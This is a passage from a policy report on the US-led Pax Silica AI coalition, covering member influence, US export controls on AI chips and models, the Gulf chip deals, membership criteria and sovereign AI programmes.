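Government help could change more decisions in poorer countries, where a loan guarantee or political risk insurance may decide whether a project goes ahead. IFP wanted to prioritize contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, but those three countries don't belong to Pax Silica.

The link between the programme and the coalition is weak. Members get what officials call a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI, but non-members can buy it too. When the Atlantic Council looked at the rules in April, members' own companies, such as South Korean chipmakers or Swedish network companies, also seemed to have no place in the consortia. The White House had announced a plan in February to include partner countries' leading firms, but the Commerce Department's guidance a month later did not mention it. If the second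 route opens consortia to such firms, the programme will give countries a much better reason to belong to the coalition.

### How much say do members have?

The State Department convened the launch in December 2025, the June summit and the November retreat. It proposes most of the projects and publishes the lists of members. Neither declaration provides for votes, a rotating chair or a way for members to add agenda items. Helberg has said the coalition exists because Washington wanted something nimbler than the G7 or G20. Those groups cannot pass binding rules either, but their presidency rotates, so each member in turn sets the agenda.

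Helberg told IANS that Pax Silica is "very flexible" and "really is meant to be a two-way street". Some evidence supports this. According to Bingcang, the Philippines refused to let American law apply in the New Clark City zone and stayed in the coalition, and Helberg now says that Manila will decide what gets built there. The Netherlands did not sign the declaration but kept its place at meetings. Because nothing in Pax Silica is binding, no member has to accept a decision it dislikes.

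The Atlantic Council views Pax Silica partly favourably. It considers the coalition less restrictive than the Biden administration's approach, which put India, Singapore and the UAE in a second tier and aimed to keep them at least a generation behind the best AI. It thinks Washington now chooses members for what they contribute, such as Japanese and South Korean chipmaking, Australian minerals and Gulf money. A country with something to contribute can presumably ask for something in return. CEPA, another Washington think tank, found the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. The June intake supports CEPA's view. Panama has its canal and Chile its minerals, but it is harder to see what Costa Rica or El Salvador adds to the AI supply chain.

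The Elcano analysis is harsher. It divides the system into allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who may buy it on terms set in Washington. Allies would be served first in a crisis, but the United States would decide what both groups get. Parts of the analysis are out of date, including its description of the EU as a guest. It also attributed the absence of India and most of south-east Asia to their lack of frontier industries, but India and the Philippines have since joined. The June order to Anthropic treated allies and clients alike, which suggests that allies are less privileged than the analysis assumed.

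Its central claim about American discretion has held up well. Members can refuse a project on their own land or decline to sign a text, but they have no formal way to change American decisions about chips, models or licences, which affect them much more. They can influence those decisions only as they could before joining, by offering or withholding something Washington wants.

The working groups could change this a little. The San Francisco Declaration does not specify who will lead them, how they will reach decisions or whether the sixteen members that did not sign may take part. If India or Japan chaired a group on AI security, and American officials had to explain a planned restriction to the group before imposing it, members would have a right to be consulted, which neither declaration gives them now.

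## How does the United States decide who gets AI chips and models?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the American rules that affect Pax Silica's members most. It administers export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or users. Its policy on AI chips has changed twice since January 2025. Individual deals with Gulf governments replaced a worldwide quota system that BIS never enforced. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has also targeted Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. There is much less written policy on AI models.

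### How a chip licence works

BIS gives every controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and the servers that contain them are 4A090. An exporter such as Nvidia checks where the chips are going, who will own or use them, and for what purpose, because any of these can mean it needs a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups. AI chips need a licence if they are going to a country in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) or D:5 (American arms embargoes). Countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, the groups for trusted partners, are exempt, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains. Since October 2023, a company based in China has needed a licence wherever its data centre is, even in Germany.

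BIS then judges each application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the application on its merits. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. If most of these chips are at least as powerful as an H100, that is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling through 2025, though approved chips are not always delivered.

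The controls still apply after the sale. Anyone who sends a chip on to another country, or hands it to another user in the same country, may need a new licence. The controls also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology, even if the chips never pass through the United States.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and then relaxed the requirement according to a country's tier:

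- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost without limit.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states, had quotas.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. A country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington. Each customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 chips, without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

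Large cloud companies could avoid the national quotas by becoming approved data centre operators. An approved company based in the top tier had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in that tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have needed at least 500,000 in the United States and another 250,000 either there or in the 18 allies, and it could have put no more than 70,000 in the UAE.

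These shares would have made the Abu Dhabi campus very difficult. A single company would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide to run 1 GW there, assuming similar chips everywhere. That is probably more than any company had at the time.

Because the rule was public, a government could see how many chips its country might receive, and a company could plan its sites years ahead. The rule also guaranteed that a large majority of compute would be in the United States and its closest allies, as many American security analysts want. But industry and partner governments protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The tiers even divided the European Union, with Germany in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in the middle one.

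Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025), but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took another eighteen months to publish a replacement. In the meantime, the older licence requirements stayed in force, and companies in countries such as Singapore continued to buy chips without a licence.

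### Deals with the Gulf

The older requirements applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so Washington could attach conditions to each shipment. The exchanges below come mainly from Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* and the Mondaq article.

| When | What the Gulf side did or promised | What it received |
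|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms | Licences for some Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft |
| 2025 | The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States | An AI cooperation agreement in May |
| October 2025 | The UAE promised matching investments of an unspecified amount | Licences for chips in the UAE, but only for American companies |
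| November 2025 | G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, accepted security and reporting conditions | Chips equal to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for each company |
| July 2026 | The UAE had supported the United States in the war with Iran | Licence-free chips for approved buyers, including G42 for 270 days |

American companies received approval before G42, even though G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and physically separated its computing systems from cameras and cooling equipment that hackers might exploit. In November, G42 received approval for 35,000 chips. At about 2 kW each, roughly the figure for Abilene, they would draw 70 MW, or only 7% of the 1 GW planned for Stargate UAE.

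It is harder to check whether the UAE is keeping its side of the bargain. The $1.4 trillion pledge covers ten years and is roughly two and a half times the country's annual economic output. G42's chief executive promised to match in the United States whatever the company builds at home, and G42 has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). Those investments are visible but far smaller than the pledge.

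The UAE gained easier access to AI chips in July 2026, when BIS moved it from country group D:4 to A:5, alongside Washington's closest partners. BIS (2026) linked the new access to the May 2025 agreement. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Everyone who uses the chips must be on the approved list. Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to add them, and BIS has promised to review each request within 30 days.

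G42 and its cloud division, Core42, are on the list only until early April 2027. To stay on it, they must have their approval renewed or become "U.S. companies". The American export control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen that phrase in such a rule, and could not tell whether registering in an American state would be enough or G42 would have to sell a majority stake. G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale. Becoming American would give the US government legal power over the operator as well as the chips. It would also mean G42 could no longer offer data centres beyond the reach of American law, because the Cloud Act would apply to it.

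Saudi Arabia has received less favourable treatment than the UAE. The Saudi company Humain publicly promised not to buy from the Chinese company Huawei and got the same number of chips as the UAE's G42. But the July rule was only for the UAE, so Humain still depends on individual licences.

Negotiated licences let officials ask for commitments they could not get through a quota, such as G42's break with Chinese suppliers, and drop a buyer who does not comply. But they are much less useful to a third country trying to work out what it would have to offer. The security conditions for G42 and Humain are not public, and the terms of access have included investment in the United States and help in a war, so India or Brazil could not plan a data centre programme around those precedents.

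### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Neither approach covered a common way around the controls. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore, because the chip never went to China. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Demand for chips jumped in south-east Asia as Chinese customers went there for computing capacity.

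Under the interim final rule of November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as a limit on data centres in the embargoed countries, but the rule depends on where the customer is based, so it covers data centres anywhere outside the United States.

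A data centre needs 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, and 12 million divided by 15,832 is 757.96. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to exceed the threshold, or five of the company's 72-chip racks. Those racks would need less than 1 MW, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 MW.

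A Chinese developer could still do useful work below the limit. At half their rated speed, 758 H100s would need about four months to do as many calculations as training DeepSeek's R1 took. As with the limit in the MIRI proposal, developers will be able to do more within this one as training gets more efficient. But frontier models take far more computing to train than R1 did, so 758 chips couldn't train one in a reasonable time.

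The rule counts data centres that pool their work over a network as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer across two sites. As the law firms describe it, though, the rule does not add up what one customer rents from several unconnected operators. Renting this way would work well for running a large model for users, though it would work poorly for training one.

### Who has to check the customers

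The chip seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, will not give Nvidia this information, BIS will presume that Nvidia knew of a forbidden use unless Nvidia resolves the doubt before shipping. Indirect use also counts towards the data centre's total, as when a Singaporean start-up rents chips there to train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

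The rule also covers chips already installed. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. This part of the rule does not exempt American cloud companies' foreign data centres.

The control does not apply to computing that a customer uses only to recommend products or posts, as online shops and social media companies do, if the exporter reports it to BIS. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its machines in Malaysia could try to rent the same kind of chips in Texas, where American officials could monitor it more easily.

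The most disputed part is that BIS now says a 2023 control already covered exports to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS tells companies that violated the control under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

A court might also ask whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it that authority, which implies it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, introduced by the Republican Michael Lawler (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, The Korea Times, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS's announcement credited the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations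 quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This unusual authorship suggests that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule, so a later administration might revise it.

### New licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users. This requirement rests on BIS's ordinary power over shipped goods, so it would probably survive a successful challenge to the limits on renting.

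The evidence for the concern is strongest in south-east Asia. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, on suspicion of diverting them to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the American government put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026 along with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own investigations into whether servers routed through Malaysia went elsewhere.

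Buyers based in the United States do not need the new licence, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, products, computing power and quantity. An American cloud company expanding in Singapore can order chips without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor must wait for officials to rule on its application. The exemption has a security rationale, because the US government can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also pushes local operators to rent from American companies or sell to them, so American companies are likely to make up more of the operator layer in these five countries.

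BIS's announcement is dated 15 November, the day Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Two Singaporean ministries responded that they were studying the details and had discussed "trusted access" for their companies with American officials, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*.

BIS will judge applications partly on how good a country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to a National Law Review (2026) summary. A government can therefore help its companies by policing chips to American standards. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Commerce can add countries to the list and has threatened import restrictions against those that tolerate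 evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Israel, another founding signatory, lost out through a separate provision. Chip factories such as TSMC's now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". This is meant to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad. But Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, and those without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

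### Does the rule change anything for the UAE?

Law firms disagree about whether the UAE faces a new licence requirement. Holland & Knight lists one, with an exception for approved buyers. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) name only the other five countries.

The July rule probably explains the difference. When BIS moved the UAE to the trusted group, it intended to keep the licence requirement for everyone not on the approved list. Mondaq noticed that the amended regulation clearly did this only for the less powerful of two classes of chip. For the more powerful class, BIS said only in the introduction that it would keep enforcing the requirement. The November rule rewrote the section containing these requirements and seems to have put the UAE condition into the binding text. If so, the provision is new, as Holland & Knight says, but it carries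 out a policy that already existed, as the other firms say.

G42 can still import chips without a licence until April. It cannot use them to serve Chinese companies above the 12 million limit, because being on the approved list does not exempt it from the controls on how buyers use chips.

| Buyer and location | Is a licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No |
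| American company in Singapore | No, but its supplier reports monthly |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes |
| Microsoft or OpenAI in the UAE | No |
| G42 in the UAE | No, until April 2027 |
| Emirati company not on the approved list | Yes |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Chinese company in any foreign country | Yes |

Every buyer in the table needs a licence if its data centre will give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP.

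### Access to models

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control specifically for model weights. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI proposal, and exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The Trump administration never enforced this control either. The November rule deleted it, and the law firms' summaries mention no replacement.

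In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control order on Anthropic's two most advanced models, even though no rule on model weights was being enforced. The order covered all foreign nationals. British and Japanese users lost access along with everyone else, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

American export law may explain why the order was based on nationality. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even in a California office, generally counts as an export to that person's country unless the person is a permanent resident. By that logic, the data centre's location does not matter.

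The interruption was short and affected two models. Foreign customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's, although a company that had built a product around one of the withdrawn models would have had to retest it on the substitute. The greater harm was that access became less predictable. The chip rules rank countries, and Britain and Japan are near the top because of decades of cooperation, but their high ranking did not protect their citizens in June.

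Foreign users regained access to both models in July, but an American order could cut them off again, whereas chips already installed would keep working. Chip buyers also know roughly what officials will consider. A Singaporean company can have its supplier apply for a licence, and Singapore's government can strengthen the application by tightening its own controls. For models, there is no public list of trusted countries or approved users that a government could try to join.

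## Which countries should a US-led coalition admit?

Pax Silica has no written membership criteria. Governments and researchers have in effect proposed three: admit only democracies, admit countries that have something the AI supply chain needs, or admit any government willing to sign.

| Membership rule | Who would be in | Who would be out | What the coalition gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
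| Democracies only | Japan, India, Germany, Canada if it wants to join | UAE, Qatar, Kazakhstan | Courts, elections and a free press in every member | Losing fast building sites and minerals, and sending their owners to China |
| Needed capability | Japan, South Korea, Australia, UAE, Kazakhstan | Most low-income countries | Chipmaking, minerals, electricity and money | Depending on members it cannot afford to expel |
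| Any willing government | Whoever signs | Countries that stay away, so far including Canada and France | Customers and diplomatic weight | Vague commitments and members with divided loyalties |

Washington has mostly followed the capability rule, and since August it has also demanded loyalty.

### Democracies only

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the fullest case for a coalition of democracies. Autocrats have always needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and armies, which may turn on their rulers. AI could free them from both constraints, and it also makes surveillance cheaper. They add that secrecy and fear of reporting bad news helped cause the Chernobyl disaster, and they quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who considers authoritarian governments "more likely to make unsafe decisions" about powerful AI.

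The point about repression applies to any autocracy that uses AI, but the one about accidents applies mainly to governments that develop frontier models. None of Pax Silica's autocracies does, so the risk of accidents is a weak reason to refuse to let them host American-run machines.

Requiring members to be democracies would exclude few of the present ones. Of the 26 signatories, only Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan would clearly have to leave. Singapore and El Salvador would be borderline, because one party has won every general election in Singapore since independence and El Salvador abolished presidential term limits in 2025.

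The loss of speed would matter more. The UAE came first in the Carnegie ranking, and many democracies have barely started building. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power in June 2026 than Amazon's single site at New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI cluster publicly known to be running. For the next few years, the United States' partners in a coalition of democracies would still be waiting for grid connections.

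Countries can also stop being democracies. In the Carnegie model, a data centre lasts twelve years, which is long enough for several elections. Pax Silica has no procedure for expelling a member that stops holding fair elections.

### Countries with something to offer

When five Latin American states joined in June, Helberg welcomed them for their strategic minerals, logistics, infrastructure and digital services, according to E-International Relations' *Between Pax Silica and WAICO*. Costa Rica and El Salvador's contribution is presumably digital services.

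If the capability rule were applied strictly, China would be the most useful member. It is the main refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks, with an average share of about 70%, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A coalition meant to reduce dependence on China therefore has to consider whose side a country is on as well as what it can supply. These criteria often conflict, since countries with minerals that both the US and China want have the least reason to pick a side.

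### Anyone who will sign

The 35 governments that signed the June statement on AI opportunity come close to an open-door coalition. Signing required nothing of them and gave them no rights they could enforce. The argument for admitting so many countries is commercial, because each one is a possible customer for American chips and models rather than Huawei's. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said that part of winning the AI race was to "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

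Admitting many countries adds less security risk than it might seem, because membership does not entitle anyone to chips. The Commerce Department still decides on licences, as Singapore found in November. But a coalition can stay this open only while membership brings few benefits. If members had guaranteed access to compute, or a vote on who gets it, current members would become much more careful about whom they admit.

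### The Gulf states

The Carnegie paper recommends that the United States work with Gulf governments without relying on them too heavily. According to the paper, these governments have "uncomfortably close ties" to China, want AI for surveillance and social control, and are in a volatile region. It argues that the United States has spent heavily to bring chipmaking home from one dangerous region and should not move its next critical technology to another.

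They also doubt that the Gulf has enough electricity. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. If the world's AI data centres draw 100 GW around the clock in 2030, they will use 876 TWh that year, more than the Gulf generated in 2023. The planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 TWh a year, or about 5% of the Gulf's 2023 output. The Gulf can host a few giant sites, but it cannot replace a wider network. Gulf sites also would not help customers in Asia who need computers nearby, or customers whose laws require their data to stay in the country.

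American officials address the worry about China by setting conditions. G42 had to cut its Chinese ties before it got chips, and BIS must approve most Emirati buyers. Helberg's argument about market share also applies in the Gulf, where someone else will build if American companies do not. The Gulf states have alternatives. The UAE's investment fund MGX is backing a data centre venture in France worth more than $30 billion. In September the Saudi company Humain, which also buys from Nvidia, launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

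Conditions like these do much less to stop host governments from using AI for surveillance, because they are designed to keep chips away from Chinese users. Emirati government agencies are among the buyers that no longer need a licence, so American officials do not review purchases by the bodies most likely to use AI to watch people. No one has publicly given a good answer to the Carnegie warning on this point.

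The authors also suspected in June that Washington was thinking mainly of the Gulf when it talked about data centre partners. The evidence since then is mixed. Germany, Italy and the EU have joined Pax Silica, but the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November included the UAE and Qatar and no EU member. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the signatories "aligned partners" and never mentions democracy or human rights.

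### Kazakhstan and the "pick a side" letter

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later, on 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other governments founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's rival body.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments behind the June statement. In the draft, officials described signing Pax Silica as a commitment that a government could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* quoted an unnamed American official as saying "you can't have it both ways". The draft did not name China.

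There is no public confirmation that the department sent the letter. Reuters could not find out when it would be sent or whether officials would change it first, and the department refused to discuss a leaked document. By late October, though, the department was taking much the same position in public, telling reporters that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision.

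Kazakhstan has suffered no visible penalty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio met its foreign minister on 19 October to discuss critical minerals, energy and digital technology, and said he was interested in an official visit. A few days later Trump sent Tokayev a warm telegram and said he looked forward to seeing him at the G20 summit in December (Trend, *Trump looks forward to meeting Tokayev at G20 summit in December*, 2026). In late November Kazakhstan still belonged to both organisations, and WAICO had grown to 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Singapore said in October that it was considering joining.

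Kazakhstan has good reasons to stay in both the American and Chinese AI initiatives. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will become a second export industry. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how much of the technology is American. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an export licence. Developers built its two main Kazakh-language models on weights that Meta had published. Firebird, an American company, plans a $10 billion site in the coal town of Ekibastuz with 100,000 Nvidia chips, about as many as OpenAI's Abilene site was running a year ago. China supplies other parts of the system, and Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

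Washington could put pressure on Kazakhstan by holding up the chip licences for Ekibastuz, which would hurt it much more than expulsion from Pax Silica. But refusing the chips would cost Nvidia a large sale and push a mineral supplier towards Beijing, which the coalition exists to prevent. The threat to withhold chips is most believable against countries whose minerals, factories or money Washington can do without.

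The case for making countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO is that China could use WAICO, its own organisation, to spread technical standards that favour Chinese equipment. Countries in both might also pass on what they learn from American partners. However, E-International Relations points out that the two bodies do not formally conflict, since Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO is a forum on governance. Kazakhstan hopes to influence AI standards through WAICO, which it cannot do through Pax Silica.

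The phrase "substantively engaging" is also very loose. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China on safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The United States also has an AI dialogue with China. A rule against passing sensitive technology to China would target the actual danger, and members could follow it without giving up a seat in Shanghai.

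Exclusivity would hurt WAICO, China's organisation, less than the drafters may have hoped. Latin American countries have divided largely according to older alignments. Governments that usually side with Washington joined Pax Silica, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela helped found WAICO. A letter is unlikely to change this. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that Beijing has to court third countries because it lacks Washington's network of allies, and that this gives "swing countries" some power. China's foreign ministry has emphasised the contrast, with its spokesperson Mao Ning objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings" in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

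### Lower-income countries

None of Pax Silica's 26 signatories is in Africa, and none is a low-income country by the World Bank's definition. Most poorer countries host no AI compute, so a rule that admits countries by capability excludes them unless they have minerals or a useful location. China has been more active in these countries. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, has found Chinese state grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients.

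Proposals to bring such countries into an American-led system mostly treat them as places to build. The Atlantic Council's proposed fund would put refineries in countries that mine the minerals, and IFP would direct American loans and guarantees to contested markets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a partner without a speciality could become a compute hub. This suits India far better than Zambia, because a hub needs a lot of spare electricity and quick permits.

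A coalition could instead give poorer members time on existing machines elsewhere. The United States had roughly 11.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of that, divided among fifty countries, would give each about 2,300, enough to train a model like DeepSeek's R1 in under two months or to run existing models for hospitals and universities. Recipients would not have to build power stations, but Washington could withdraw their access at any time.

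### The Philippine zone

The planned zone at New Clark City is the best test of what a middle-income member gains from hosting. Supporters cite a forecast of 130,000 to 190,000 jobs. On 1,620 hectares, that is 80 to 117 jobs per hectare, which only factories could reach. Data centres need a lot of power and land but few permanent staff. If investors prefer data centres, the surrounding region will bear much the same burden for a small fraction of the jobs.

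Opponents say the project would cause harm far beyond its site. The Center for Environmental Concerns, a Philippine campaign group quoted by Chossudovsky in *COP31 Abroad, Pax Silica at Home* (2026), includes mining, power lines, water use and electronic waste in the project's footprint, in a country that already struggles to secure enough energy. Students from seven schools and colleges in and around Baguio marched against the plan on 13 November. Chossudovsky's article is openly hostile to Pax Silica, and its account of the damage is as speculative as the official job forecast, since investors had not submitted a development plan when senators asked about it in August.

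The benefits are less clear than the burdens. Land, water and electricity would come from Central Luzon, and the Aeta families who may have to move would lose the most. The profits would go to investors, probably mostly foreign, and Manila would collect whatever taxes the final agreement allows. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying in December 2025 that his goal was "to make America the arsenal of AI in this century". Filipinos can reasonably ask what their country would receive for supplying that arsenal. A share of the computing power that the zone helps to produce would be a more lasting benefit than construction work, but nothing made public so far would give any to Philippine universities or companies.

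### What "inclusive" should measure

Member count is the easiest measure of how inclusive a coalition is, and the least useful to a government. By that measure, China's organisation, with 37 members, is more inclusive than Pax Silica, with 26. But a government can't tell from either number whether Kenya or Costa Rica will be able to run a model next year.

Access to compute is a better measure for countries that want to use AI. Pax Silica does badly on this measure, even for rich members. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told The Korea Times that access to advanced AI for countries like Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". A coalition could improve access without admitting anyone new by promising each member a fixed amount of computing time and publishing whether the member received it.

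Votes matter most to countries that fear domination, because a government without a vote can lose its access whenever a stronger member changes its mind. No member of Pax Silica has a vote. Each partner's share of the vote also shrinks as a coalition grows. If Washington kept 52% of the votes, as in MacAskill's design, ten partners with equal shares would have 4.8% each and forty would have 1.2% each. Washington could still decide every simple-majority vote alone, so its partners' votes would matter only for decisions that required a larger majority.

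Giving members votes would also make it riskier to admit autocracies. By hosting machines run by American companies, the UAE gets rent, jobs and some leverage. With a vote on who may train a frontier model, or on what safeguards such a model needs, it would also help govern the technology for everyone else. The democratic test therefore makes more sense as a condition for voting than for joining.

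## What does a country gain from a sovereign AI programme?

Pax Silica guarantees its members neither computing time nor a vote, so many governments are also paying for AI that they hope to control themselves. They call this sovereign AI. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide it into four parts:

- Data: who owns and manages the information that trains a model or passes through it.
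- Compute: the chips, servers and cloud services.
- Models: who controls the models that people in the country use.
- Norms: whether those models work in local languages and fit local laws and values.

No country fully controls all four. The United States needs foreign minerals and Taiwanese chip factories, China still relies on American chip technology, and Europe relies on American cloud companies. Control of each part is also a matter of degree. For example, a law may require hospital records to stay on servers inside the country, but a foreign company may run those servers.

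Singh and Sengupta score each of the four parts between 0 and 1 and measure a country's sovereignty as a weighted average of the scores. The score for models depends partly on data and compute, since nobody can train a model without both. Suppose the four parts have equal weight and a country scores 0.6 for data, 0.5 for compute and 0.7 for norms. Its score for models is 0.35, with 0.2 from its spending on models and 0.15 from the combination of data and compute (say, half of 0.6 × 0.5). The average is then about 0.54. If the country lost all its compute, the average would fall to about 0.38.

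In the same model, the benefits of opening up to foreign partners grow more and more slowly, while the risks grow in proportion to openness. Complete isolation is therefore best only if even the first foreign partnership would do more harm than good.

The average score is useful for planning a budget but misleading in a dispute, when a country's weakest part matters more. A country that scores 0.38 because it has no compute cannot run any model at home, however good its data laws are.

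*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, meaning the practical ability to see what a system is doing and change it. In the Tampere example, Finland has legal sovereignty, but the American cloud company's engineers have most of the operational sovereignty.

### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for "AI gigafactories", large AI data centres that companies would build with public support. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had expected four or five, as ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports.

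Progress since then has been slow. Officials had hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but the formal call opened on 30 July 2026. Bids were originally due on 12 November. The deadline for the three largest sites has moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). Bidders for the four medium sites have until 4 February 2027, because governments need more time to approve their contributions. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and hopes projects will start within a year.

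EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, set these terms:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
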